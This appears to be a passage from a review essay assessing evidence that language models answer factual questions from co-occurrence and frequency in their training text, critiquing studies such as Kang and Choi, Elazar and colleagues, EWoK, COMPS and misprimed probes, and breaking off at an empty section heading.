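A researcher first has to decide how close together two names must be to count as occurring together. Kang and Choi counted documents that contain both names, while Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, counted sentences. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted the fixed-length sequences of text that training programs feed to a model. These sequences often split a document, so two names at opposite ends of a long document may never reach the model together. Merullo and colleagues searched the exact sequences used to train OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training text. They looked for about 10,000 terms in 2 trillion tokens, which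 took about a day on 900 processors. The resulting counts were about 94% as large as whole-document counts, so for OLMo, counting whole documents would have worked nearly as well with less computation.

Matching names causes larger errors. A document may call the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, "Buffalo", "the Bills" or just "the team", and "Buffalo" may also mean the city. For *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled each mention of an entity in English Wikipedia with the entity it refers to. They used hyperlinks, a program that matches names to database entries, and another that links phrases such as "the team" to what they refer to. As searches returned more passages, those using these labels stayed more than 97% precise, while the precision of searches for strings of text fell as low as 27%.

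Kandpal and colleagues also labelled entities, using an older program that took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text. When a question named several entities, they kept the one that co-occurred most with the answer. They dropped any question if they found no document containing both the entity and the answer. Kang and Choi matched words instead, so their count for a man called Tim Mitchell presumably includes every Tim Mitchell in the text.

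Public search tools have made counting much easier. One of them, infini-gram, indexes several open training sets and takes about thirty milliseconds to count how often an exact sequence of tokens occurs. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) describes its limits. A sentence reprinted with a different quotation mark is a different sequence, so the count for a sentence is only a minimum. A failed query returns nothing, which looks like a count of zero, so every batch of queries in that study starts with a sentence known to be in the text.

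The infini-gram index for OLMo-2 also omits the separate text from the last stage of the models' training. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) takes its counts from both of OLMo-2's training sets. It finds that the verb tenses the models predict for different years match predictions built from these counts more closely than they match random baselines. Comparing whole sets of predictions uses more information than checking whether the top answer is right.

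### A ranking made from counts alone

Kang and Choi tested three sizes of GPT-Neo (125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), all trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. They took facts from 41 relations in LAMA, using 8,856 for testing and 20,662 for fine-tuning. They also built baselines that use no language model, including one that ranks the possible answers by how often each appears in the same document as the subject.

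The comparison used three lists of possible answers. The longest contained the whole vocabulary except very common words such as "the". The middle one contained every word that was the right answer to some question in the data, and the shortest contained only the right answers to questions about the same relation. With the shortest list, the co-occurrence baseline recalled about 60% of the facts, about as many as GPT-J.

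The shortest list helps the baseline a lot. Counts contain no information about the relation, but a list of only the answers to questions about capitals supplies much of it. For "The capital of Canada is", the baseline no longer has to reject "hockey", "French", or any city that isn't the answer to another question about capitals. Its 60% score therefore shows how much a test with such lists can reward association, and Kang and Choi are right to warn that co-occurrence may inflate scores. A program that had only the counts would do worse on an open question.

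Nor does an equal score show that GPT-J works in the same way as the baseline. Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, examined this problem with 719 questions from US medical licensing exams, each of which describes a patient and offers five diagnoses. They used GPT-4o to pick out five findings from each description, such as "drooping eyelid", and counted how often each finding appears near each diagnosis in the training text. Their program combines the counts as if the findings were independent once the diagnosis is known:

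score(d) = Σ log(C(d, xᵢ) + δ) − (k − 1) log(C(d) + δ)

Here C(d) is the count for diagnosis d, C(d, xᵢ) is the count for d together with finding xᵢ, k is the number of findings, and δ is a small constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. The second term stops a diagnosis from ranking first just because people write about it often.

With counts from OLMo's training text, the program got 46.7% of the questions right, while an instruction-tuned OLMo with 7 billion parameters got 44.1%. Guessing would get 20%. Both were right on 24.8% of the questions. That is much closer to the 20.6% expected if their successes were unrelated (0.467 × 0.441) than to the roughly 44% expected if they had succeeded on the same questions. The counting program uses only five short findings, so some of the difference may come from details in the description that it leaves out. Still, OLMo can't simply be reproducing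 this program's ranking. Kang and Choi report no such overlap figure for GPT-J and their baseline, so the tie between those two doesn't show how GPT-J reached its answers.

### Counting the wrong answers

Kang and Choi's most direct evidence of co-occurrence bias comes from GPT-J's mistakes. When asked where Tim Mitchell was born, the model answered London instead of Detroit. London appeared with his name in 246 documents, and Detroit in 19. The model also named Google as the owner of Bell Labs, when the expected answer was Nokia. Google appeared with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents, and Nokia in 1,744. In 38% of the model's failures, its answer appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did.

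They also grouped the failures by the conditional probability of the right answer, which is the share of documents mentioning the subject that also mention that answer. For each group, the table shows the average conditional probability of the right answer and of GPT-J's answer, and how often GPT-J's answer had the higher count.

| Group | Right answer | GPT-J's answer | GPT-J's answer more frequent (%) |
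|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 15 |
| 1/4 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 42 |
| 1/8 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 56 |
| 1/16 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 70 |
| 1/32 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 78 |
| 1/64 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 85 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 95 |
| All failures | 0.46 | 0.35 | 38 |

The rise from 0% to 95% is partly a result of defining the groups by how often the right answer appears. In the top group, the right answer appears in every document that mentions the subject, so no other word can have a higher count. In the bottom group, it appears in about 1% of the subject's documents, so a wrong answer needs very little association with the subject to have a higher count. The average for GPT-J's answers changes much less, from 0.42 to 0.26. Even if a model's wrong answers had the same range of counts in every group, the last column would still rise steeply.

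The 38% figure also needs a chance baseline, and Kang and Choi don't give one. Suppose a list has m candidates and the right answer ranks r-th by its count with the subject. A model that picked a wrong candidate at random would choose one with a higher count with probability

(r − 1) / (m − 1)

Random choice would give 5% if the right answer ranks sixth of 101, and 50% if it ranks 51st. Without knowing the right answer's typical rank among the failures, we can't tell how 38% compares with random choice.

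The rate is probably above chance, because even in the bottom group GPT-J's answers appear in about a quarter of the subject's documents on average, and a randomly chosen city or company would rarely appear in that many. But a model that just preferred famous names, such as London, would also beat random choice. A better baseline would take the wrong answers GPT-J gave to other questions about the same relation and count how often they co-occur with the subject more than the right answer does. If that happens nearly as often as it does with GPT-J's actual answers, the model's preference has little to do with the subject.

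In the other 62% of failures, GPT-J's answer did not appear with the subject more often than the right answer did. Across all failures, the right answer appeared with the subject more often on average. Co-occurrence bias could explain at most a substantial minority of these errors.

### Larger models and fine-tuning

Before fine-tuning, larger models recalled more facts, but models of every size were less accurate on facts whose answer appeared in a smaller share of the documents mentioning the subject. Kang and Choi then tested GPT-3.5, with a reported 175 billion parameters, and two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They used counts from the Pile as a stand-in for these models' unpublished training text. These models were more accurate overall but showed the same pattern.

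The stand-in is reasonable for this purpose. Kandpal and colleagues compared document counts for the same trivia questions in four large training sets, including the Pile, and found rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, so facts that are rare in one large collection tend to be rare in the others. These correlations are weaker evidence of which of two similar candidates appeared more often in GPT-4's training text, but Kang and Choi didn't attempt that comparison, since they counted wrong answers only for GPT-J.

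They measured only frequency dependence across model sizes, which limits their conclusion that co-occurrence bias persists as models grow. Testing that conclusion directly would require repeating the count of wrong answers for each size and checking whether the excess over a chance baseline shrinks.

Fine-tuning on the 20,662 training facts raised accuracy on the test facts considerably and left little difference between the model sizes. Accuracy still depended on how often a fact appeared in the Pile. All the models except the smallest memorised most of the training facts, but they had more trouble with those that were rare in the Pile, even after being fine-tuned on them.

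Kang and Choi also tried to reduce the bias by removing the 10%, 30% or 50% of training facts with the highest conditional probabilities before fine-tuning GPT-J. For comparison, they fine-tuned the model on sets with the same number of facts removed at random. On the full original training set, the model fine-tuned on the filtered set did better than the comparison model on rare facts and worse on common ones. The two performed about the same on the test facts, which neither had seen in fine-tuning.

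The filtered model may have done better on the training set because it was trained on more of the rare facts it was later tested on. Removing the most common half keeps all the rarest facts, while removing half at random discards about half of them. The lack of any gain on new facts fits this explanation, though one would also expect it if the facts are mostly arbitrary.

### The exposure objection

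The main objection to all of this evidence is that a model has more chances to learn a fact when its terms co-occur more often, so even a model that used no shortcut would do better on frequent pairs. The objection also applies to some wrong answers, because a model that hasn't learned a person's birthplace has to guess, and a city that often appears with the person is a sensible guess. Elazar and colleagues give the example of choosing Rome for Enrico Fermi because the name is Italian. They argue that such guesses are reasonable for facts missing from the training text, but that relying on association for facts in Wikipedia, which their models had trained on, suggests a failure to generalise. One possible reply is that a model may not learn a fact from a single appearance in the training text.

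Kandpal and colleagues tested whether the link between pair counts and accuracy could be explained by another factor, such as fame. Accuracy also rises with the number of documents that mention the question's entity alone, or the answer alone. But among questions whose pair appeared in fewer than five documents, these single counts no longer predicted accuracy. The pair itself therefore seems to matter, beyond the popularity of the entity and the answer.

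Another possibility was that questions about rare facts are harder. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, human annotators were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training text, the opposite of the models. But the annotators could read the relevant Wikipedia text, so their accuracy shows that these questions are not harder to understand but is little evidence about whether the answers are harder to remember. When Kandpal and colleagues also gave GPT-Neo models the right paragraph, the models showed the same trend as the annotators. The models' difficulty with rare facts therefore comes from recalling the answer rather than understanding the question.

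In the strongest test, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of web text. They then chose 100 trivia questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document that contained a chosen question's pair (about 30% of C4), and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many documents and changed little on those that had few, where the first model had already done poorly. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, so the researchers looked only at the questions whose documents they had deleted.

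The experiment gives good evidence that these documents cause the higher accuracy, but it can't show how, because deleting a document removes both the pairing and any statement of the fact. A better test of the shortcut would delete only documents that contain the pair but nothing relevant to the question, like many of those checked by hand. If accuracy then fell, bare pairings must have been helping. If it fell only after documents that state the fact were deleted, exposure to the fact would be the better explanation.

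### Keeping the pair and changing the relation

Elazar and colleagues tried to separate the pairing from the fact without retraining. They reasoned that a model relying on the pairing should give the same answer even when the relation in the sentence changes. They wrote 194 sentence patterns, called anti-patterns, for 35 relations. Each takes the same type of answer as the original but has a different meaning. For example, "X acquired Y" replaces "X worked for Y". In another example, BERT completed "Paris is not the capital of" with "France", the country most often mentioned in the same sentence as Paris.

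To turn this into an estimate of cause, they drew a graph of which variables they believed could affect which others. If Z stands for everything that influences both a cause X and an outcome Y, a standard formula gives the effect of setting X to a chosen value:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

The sum runs over the values of Z. The term do(X) means that someone sets X, as in an experiment, instead of observing it. Here, X records whether a word is the subject's most frequent companion, Y records whether the model answers with that word, and Z is the co-occurrence count, sorted into five ranges. For each subject and sentence pattern, the study compares the most frequent companion with the next most frequent. The effect is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the model answers with each.

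They estimated two other effects in the same way. One is a preference for the word that most often appears with a wording, whatever the subject. The other comes from having the exact sentence in the training text.

| Model | Companion of the subject | Companion of the wording | Exact sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 18.5 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| BERT-large | 19.8 | 9.3 | 4.1 |
| ALBERT-base | 14.5 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
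| ALBERT-large | 14.0 | 8.2 | 6.3 |
| ALBERT-xlarge | 15.2 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 16.5 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained | 5.8 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

For BERT and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, the word that appears most often with the subject has the largest effect. Untrained models with random parameters scored close to zero on this measure, so the calculation alone doesn't produce the effect. The effect varies widely between relations. Across 25 retrained copies of BERT, it was about 58 points for manufacturers and for "capital of", but only 2 points for places of birth. For many kinds of fact, it would therefore be wrong to say that BERT answers from co-occurrence.

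Elazar and colleagues trained their own RoBERTa on the same text as BERT, yet its subject effect was less than a third as large. The counts were the same for both models, so they can't be the only cause of the effect. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from BERT's extra training task, judging whether one sentence follows another. The effect shows no clear trend with size across the four ALBERT models.

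Testing with anti-patterns comes closer to isolating the shortcut than counting alone, since a model that used the relation should change its answer when the relation changes. But many anti-patterns have no single right answer. For example, "X never listens to Y music" fits almost any genre, and a model may choose the most familiar word because the sentence does so little to narrow the options. Part of the measured effect could come from such cases.

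The control for exposure is also rough. The top range covers every count above 1,000, so it includes both Paris with France (31,535 sentences) and Paris with Germany (3,042), despite the tenfold difference. More seriously, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, the formula gives the true effect only if Z includes every common influence, and no test can confirm this. Their estimates are therefore stronger evidence of a shortcut than a correlation, but weaker evidence than a training experiment that changed the pairings and left the stated facts alone.

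### Results from models with open training data

OLMo lets researchers follow the relationship between counts and answers during training. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo on 1,197 facts in each of 12 languages. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's document count and the probability of recalling it was weak after about 41 billion tokens, strong by about 125 billion, and 0.93 by the end of the training they studied.

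That coefficient relates counts to success rates and is much less informative about individual facts. Liu and colleagues also looked for the document count that best separates the facts OLMo recalls from those it doesn't. In English, the best cutoff was 108 documents, which classified 82% of the facts correctly. But OLMo recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting success every time would be almost as accurate. Only 7 of the facts it recalled fell below the cutoff. By subtraction, OLMo failed on about 200 facts that had at least 108 documents. Rarity can't easily explain these errors, which make up most of its English failures. Explaining them would require counts for the wrong answers, which this analysis doesn't include.

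The other languages provide a different exception. In Catalan, OLMo recalled 384 facts that fell below that language's best cutoff. Liu and colleagues attribute such cases mainly to transfer from English, where the same facts appear more often. This transfer is limited and works mostly for relations between named entities, often in languages that use the Latin alphabet. A model can thus recall a fact even when it has rarely seen the two words together in one language, but it may still be relying on the frequent English pair.

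Merullo and colleagues looked for a link between counts and the model's internal workings. For each relation, they approximated the model's route from subject to answer with one linear formula:

o ≈ W s + b

Here, s is the model's internal representation of the subject, o is the representation from which it produces the answer, and W and b are constants the researchers estimated from eight examples of the relation. To test a formula, they used it to edit the representation of, say, Miles Davis and checked whether the model then named another musician's instrument. The success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and answers co-occurred on average, compared with 0.66 for the subject's frequency and 0.59 for the answer's.

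The formulas worked consistently once the average pair had appeared about 1,000 times for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. Three models are too few to establish an effect of size. The results fit the exposure explanation fairly well, because a formula that works for a whole relation is more than a list of separate word pairs. But a pair doesn't always have to appear often for a model to answer correctly. Given five worked examples, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although each star and its constellation appeared together in only about 21 training sequences on average.

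Gottesman and colleagues trained their own models, with 170 million, 600 million and 1 billion parameters, on the labelled Wikipedia text. The best overall score on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, was 7.4%, but the best score on pairs that co-occurred frequently was 66%. Larger models improved mainly on the frequent pairs, so in this size range dependence on frequency increased with size. The formula that Smith and colleagues fitted to model size and topic frequency would predict this for models with low scores. The models also learned facts better from passages that named the entities explicitly than from passages that referred to them with words such as "the team", a difference that string searches can't detect.

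Some errors have little connection to co-occurrence. *HALoGEN* (2025), a study of false statements by language models, examined samples of 100 errors from each of OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3 in a task involving the lifetimes of two people. The two names rarely appeared in the same document in the training collections it searched, so a learned pairing is an unlikely cause. In another task, when the Llama models were wrong about where a US senator had studied, the text searched for those models often contained the right answer.

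In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used counts in a way that largely avoids the exposure objection. They asked questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger, and counted how often each name appears on its own. France appears more often, but Brazil is larger. Frequent mentions of France may teach a model the country's area, but knowing the area would not lead it to answer "France". They also asked which of the two is smaller, which reverses the right answer and leaves the counts unchanged. These questions test for a preference for frequent names, which is a simpler shortcut than co-occurrence.

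For each saved version of the OLMo-2 models, the researchers predicted the model's choices from the ratio of the two names' counts in the training text up to that point, the names' order in the question, and the ratio of the true values. They then removed each predictor in turn to see how much worse the predictions became. For the first public version of the 32-billion-parameter model, saved after 9 billion training tokens, name frequency was the best predictor in 15 of 18 tests. These included 8 of the 9 tests that asked for the smaller value, where the more frequent name is usually the wrong answer.

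When asked which country is larger, models of every size soon lost the frequency preference, but not all of them replaced it with knowledge. The 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models began to favour the first or the last name instead, and never learned the comparison. The 13-billion-parameter model learned it after about 1 trillion tokens and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion. Even the largest model had trouble with some of the other comparisons.

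Chan and colleagues could test for causation only in models they trained themselves, which had 163 million parameters. When they made all countries appear about equally often in the training text, the early preference for frequent names became much weaker and the models learned the comparison sooner. Evening out the counts meant choosing different passages, which also changed the topics. With the natural, uneven counts, the preference shrank during training but never disappeared, and the models remained more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent name.

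## Matched sentence pairs and misleading context

A minimal pair is two test items with one small difference that reverses the correct answer, like the questions about which of two countries is larger and which is smaller. A model that responds only to what the items share can't get both right. Researchers write the items themselves, so they can use the method on models whose training text is secret.

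### What a pair cancels

Swapping two words is not enough. "The fox chased the rabbit" and "The rabbit chased the fox" contain the same words, but a model may prefer the first because people write it more often. Many tests therefore keep the scored text the same and change what comes before it. To see why this helps, split the log-probability of a target sentence T after a context C into three parts:

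log P(T | C) = a(T) + b(C) + m(T, C)

Here a(T) is how probable the target is in general, b(C) is how much the context raises or lowers the probability of every target, and m(T, C) is how well the target fits the context. When a tester compares the same target after two contexts, a(T) cancels, along with the effect of how common the target's words are. But b(C) doesn't cancel, so a context that makes every target more likely can score higher for that reason alone.

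A pair of pairs deals with this by adding a second target that fits the other context. If one context raised both targets equally, the model would get one comparison right and the other wrong, which is no better than guessing. To get both right, it needs m(T, C). That term still includes word associations: "vegetables" in the context can make "carrots" more likely in the target even if the model hasn't understood the sentence. Test designers have to control such associations by choosing the wording carefully.

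### EWoK and the piano

Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, built a test of basic knowledge from pairs of pairs. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left in one context and right in the other. The targets are "The piano is right of Ali" and "The piano is left of Ali". If Ali turns left, the piano ends up on the right, so a model earns half a point for each of these:

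P(piano right | turns left) > P(piano right | turns right)

P(piano left | turns right) > P(piano left | turns left)

Suppose a model gives "piano right" a log-probability of −12 after the left turn and −13 after the right turn, and gives "piano left" −10 and −11. The rule never compares the two targets, so it doesn't matter that "piano left" is more probable after both turns. Both targets are more probable after the left turn, which is correct only for "piano right", so the model scores 0.5. A model that merely repeated words from the context would score 0, because it would make "piano left" more probable after the left turn and "piano right" more probable after the right turn, and both are wrong.

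The test has 4,374 items in 11 domains, from social relations to the properties of materials. Ivanova and colleagues made them by filling 880 templates with five sets of names, objects and places. They tested 20 open models with 1.3 billion to 70 billion parameters. The best, an instruction-tuned Falcon with 40 billion, scored 0.80. People scored 0.95, even though each person saw only one of an item's four combinations and so couldn't compare them.

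Larger models did better, but not by much. The table compares base models of two sizes from the same family.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Share of the gap to people closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 and 7 billion | 0.678 | 0.714 | 13 |
| MPT, 7 and 30 billion | 0.733 | 0.757 | 11 |
| Llama 3, 8 and 70 billion | 0.746 | 0.775 | 14 |
| Falcon, 7 and 40 billion | 0.723 | 0.783 | 26 |

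Training text made a larger difference than any of these increases in size. Microsoft's phi-1 and phi-1.5 both have 1.3 billion parameters, but phi-1 scored 0.52 and phi-1.5 scored 0.73. Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Changing only the names, objects and places moved the scores of phi-1.5 and phi-2 by about seven points, though such changes shouldn't affect a model that knows the concepts.

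Models did best on social interactions, such as helping and hindering, with an average of 0.86. They did worst on spatial relations, averaging 0.62. The best model reached 0.75 on these, compared with 0.96 for people. Many people also wrongly accepted that a bakery north of Chao is south of Chao once Chao turns around, although compass directions don't depend on which way a person faces.

The scores also depend on how the models are tested. When Ivanova and colleagues asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to rate each combination from 1 to 5, and counted equal ratings as failures, its score fell from 0.78 to 0.59. The 7-billion-parameter MPT fell from 0.73 to 0.02 because it gave nearly every combination the same rating. The newest models in the comparison date from early 2024, so the scores are poor evidence about current models.

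### A baseline that scores below chance

To check for shortcuts, Ivanova and colleagues built a bag-of-words baseline, which ignores word order. It adds up the word vectors in each context and each target, using word2vec (an older method similar to GloVe), and matches each target with the context that has the more similar vector. The baseline scored 0.39, so the models that scored near 0.80 must be using information that it lacks.

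Two features of the items may explain why the baseline falls below the chance level of 0.5, though the paper doesn't give a reason. In some items, such as the piano one, the context that shares a word with the target is the wrong one. In others, the two contexts contain the same words in a different order, such as "A pays salary to B" and "B pays salary to A", so the baseline computes the same vector for both. If ties count as failures, it scores zero on these items.

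More troublingly, the baseline's scores across domains and versions of the test predicted the models' scores but not people's. This fits the idea that models do better where word associations favor the correct answer, but doesn't establish it, because there are only 11 domains and they differ in many respects. For example, people rarely write down where objects stand relative to each other, which could make spatial items hard for models whatever method they use. The study's analysis of word frequency shows how misleading comparisons across domains can be. Models did worse overall on items with common words because the hardest domains happen to use them, but did better on those items once the analysis allowed for domain. Ivanova and colleagues' published regression has no term for the baseline's score, so it doesn't test whether the baseline would still predict models' scores after allowing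 for domain.

### Properties of robins, penguins and wugs

Like COPEN's property task, *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) tests knowledge of properties, but it uses matched sentences such as "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly". A model is right if it gives "can fly" a higher probability after "A robin" than after "A penguin". The test has 49,280 pairs covering 521 concepts, and the main experiments used 22 models with 11 million to 6 billion parameters.

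Each true sentence is paired with four false ones, each of which names a different wrong concept. For "A zebra has striped patterns", the false sentences replace the zebra with a horse (closest in a tree of categories), a deer (most properties in common), a giraffe (closest GloVe vector, to represent co-occurrence) and a bat (chosen at random). Models were much better at rejecting random concepts than similar ones. GPT-J, the best model on similar concepts, got 76% right when the wrong concept had the closest GloVe vector, only slightly more than the 71% the weakest model got with random concepts. GPT-J rejected all four wrong concepts in 53% of cases, compared with about 6% expected from guessing.

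Models scored about the same on all three kinds of similar concept, so co-occurrence misled them no more than similarity in general. But the three kinds overlap, since a giraffe resembles a zebra in other ways besides having a similar GloVe vector.

Misra and colleagues then tested whether models apply a category's properties to new members. They used made-up words such as "wug", which models can't have learned to associate with flying from ordinary text about robins. The table shows the average accuracy of the 22 models on items about animals, where guessing would score 50%.

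| Test | Example of a correct sentence | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Known animal | A robin can fly. | 67.1 |
| New member | A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | 68.9 |
| Distractor first | A dax is a penguin. A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | 59.2 |
| Distractor in between | A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin. Therefore, a wug can fly. | 47.2 |

Without a distractor, one version of the text mentions a robin and the other a penguin, so a model could succeed just by associating "robin" with "fly". When models got the known animal wrong, they still got the new animal right 41.3% of the time, apparently without the knowledge they needed. With a distractor, both versions mention both birds, and the tester compares "a wug can fly" with "a dax can fly". The association now helps only if the model has linked the wug to the robin.

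Sentence order had a large effect on scores. A model that always gave the property to the most recently introduced creature would score 100% with the distractor first and 0% with it in between. Averaging the actual scores for the two orders cancels this preference and gives 53.2%, about three points above chance. Much of the success on the version without a distractor may therefore not have come from inheritance.

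GPT-J clearly shows the preference for recent words. Without a distractor, it correctly gave "has hooves" a higher probability for a fep that is a horse than for one that is a dog. After "A fep is a horse. A wug is a dog", it gave "has hooves" a higher probability for the wug than for the fep. With the distractor in between, GPT-J scored up to 26.2 points below chance, counting only properties it had attributed correctly to the known animals. Random guessing would score about 50%, so a result this low suggests that the model consistently followed a wrong rule.

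In the GPT-2 family and the family that includes GPT-J, this failure got worse as models grew, a pattern called inverse scaling. The trend did not continue steadily in GPT-3. On a subset of 1,200 pairs with the distractor in between, all four sizes scored below chance, but the largest, with 175 billion parameters, did better than the next largest. Versions trained further on code or human demonstrations were no more robust. Misra and colleagues didn't test people on these items, so it is unknown how much the distractors would trouble human readers.

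*XCOMPS* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) translated the known-concept part of the test into 17 languages. GPT-4o produced most of the translations, and human experts corrected them. The study tested one model, an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The model easily rejected the claim that a wren is used for heating food, but was less accurate when the wrong object was a coffee maker, a refrigerator or a kettle. It also did worse in languages with less training text. Similar objects lowered its accuracy whether the researchers had chosen them by category, shared properties or co-occurrence, so these results don't isolate the effect of co-occurrence either.

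### Whether examples repair the failure

A model given "wug" and "dax" with no explanation may not recognise the task. So Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024), in *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, gave 12 models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters instructions and up to six solved examples. But if the creature with the property always comes first in the examples, a model can learn the shortcut of picking the first one. The researchers used examples that fitted either this rule or the opposite rule of picking the most recent creature, then tested the models on items where the rule worked and items where it failed.

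In the original format, accuracy rose with the number of examples until it roughly matched the models' accuracy on known animals. With instructions but no examples, the models performed at chance on average. The gains from examples were less reliable when the researchers turned the statement into a question, such as "Which one of them has a flat tail?" The answer was then one of the two made-up words, and many base models, including GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, followed the position rule even where it gave the wrong answer. Mistral and Gemma 2 sometimes leaned towards the rule but stayed above chance.

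The four instruction-tuned models did consistently better than chance in both formats. One of them, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, still favoured the creature mentioned first, even after examples in which the most recent one was always the correct answer. These results weaken the claim that models can't pass properties to new members of a category. They also show that the original failure depended heavily on format and sentence order, so it is weak evidence of a general lack of conceptual knowledge.

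### Category membership or similarity

A model that correctly concludes that robins share a property of birds might be using the fact that robins are birds, or only the similarity between "robin" and "bird". *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2025) tested four instruction-tuned models of 2 to 9 billion parameters with questions such as whether corgis are "daxable" if dogs are. The property is made up, so the models can't have memorized the answer.

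Half of the questions paired a category with a real member and half with a non-member. Some non-members were very similar to the category. For example, by a measure based on people's judgments of which object is the odd one out, a bee is more similar to the average bird (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82). The models correctly extended the property to members and withheld it from non-members 79% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and the measure used to choose the non-members. They were also more likely to answer yes when the pair was more similar. The rank correlation with similarity was 0.59 to 0.68 for the measure based on people's judgments and 0.26 to 0.42 for one based on text.

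These correlations overstate the role of similarity. Members of a category tend to resemble it, so a model that used only category membership would also produce a positive correlation. Comparisons within each group, members or outsiders, are more informative. In both groups, the models favored extending the property more strongly when similarity was high, but they usually extended it to members and not to outsiders. It seems that membership determines most answers and similarity affects how strongly a model favors them.

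Rodriguez and colleagues also intervened inside the models. They looked for a part of the internal representation that carries the judgment "B is a kind of A", copied it from a question about birds and robins into one about birds and orchids, and checked whether the answer changed from no to yes. On a balanced set of questions based on people's judgments, the swaps worked as expected 80–85% of the time. On questions where membership and similarity pointed in opposite directions, the rate fell to 63–67%. With the text-based measure, it fell much less, from 86–90% to 81–85%. The part that carries category membership therefore also carries similarity.

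People also rely on similarity, so a model that does so is not necessarily defective. In the psychologist Steven Sloman's 1998 experiments, people were more willing to extend a property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, though they agreed that both are birds. Relying on similarity is still a shortcut when the question is about membership, because it makes a model less sure about penguins for no good reason.

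### Misleading words before a question

Another way to test how reliably a model recalls a fact is to put a distracting word before an unchanged question. Kassner and Schütze (2019) did this in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, using LAMA facts that BERT-large had recalled correctly. BERT completed "Birds can" with "fly", but it completed "Talk? Birds can" with "talk". They called the added word a misprime, after priming in psychology, in which one stimulus influences the response to the next.

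They compared several kinds of misprime. For "Munich is located in", the misprime might be a random word ("Dinosaurs?"), an answer to another question about the same relation ("Somalia?"), or a wrong answer that BERT had ranked highly ("Prussia?"). Another version put 20 neutral sentences such as "Good to know" between the highly ranked wrong answer and the question. BERT's accuracy started at 100% because of how they chose the facts, and the table shows how many points it lost.

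| Facts | Random word | Answer to another question | Highly ranked wrong answer | The same, 20 sentences earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata, one-to-one | 12.7 | 20.6 | 30.1 | 28.1 |
| Wikidata, many-to-one | 22.1 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 41.2 |
| Wikidata, many-to-many | 26.6 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 43.9 |
| Common sense | 52.1 | 59.6 | 82.9 | 70.6 |

Misprimes caused the most errors when they were wrong answers that BERT already considered likely. For birthplaces, where BERT was less confident in its correct answers, these misprimes eliminated 99.5% of them. One-to-one facts such as capitals were affected least. The misprime seems to add to whatever preference a model already has, so a large drop in accuracy shows that the right answers had only a small lead, but not whether that lead came from co-occurrence or from a stored fact. Kassner and Schütze assumed that people would ignore the extra word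 but didn't test this, and a reader could reasonably take "Kiev?" before a question about someone's birthplace as a hint.

Pandia and Ettinger (2021), in *Sorting through the noise*, placed distractors within a coherent text. A model is told that Sebastian lives in France and has to name the capital of Sebastian's country. Every model they tested, from the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families, could do this. They then added a clause such as "and Rowan lives in Indonesia". One such distractor cut accuracy sharply, while a second or third lowered it little further and sometimes raised it. Unrelated additions, such as Rowan driving a car, lowered the probability of the right answer more gradually.

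The distractor hurt performance most when it came after the person in the question. When the question was about Rowan, whose country came last, the sharp drop disappeared for nearly every model. Both this study and COMPS found that models favour recent words. But in this study, larger models within a family were mostly more robust to the distractor, the opposite of the COMPS result with the distractor in between.

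*Counterfactual reasoning* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2022) keeps a cue word in place while changing the right answer. After "If cats had liked vegetables", families would feed their cats carrots. If the next sentence begins "In reality", the right answer is fish, though "vegetables" still suggests carrots. On a large set of generated items, GPT-3 chose the carrot-type answer 71.3% of the time in the imaginary case and 28.0% after the return to reality. GPT-2 barely changed, from 53.7% to 51.9%, and RoBERTa went from 61.4% to 57.3%. On a smaller set written for experiments with people, GPT-3's rate fell only from 68.8% to 56.2%. GPT-3, the larger model, responded to more than the cue word, but the cue still influenced it.

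### Contextual entrainment

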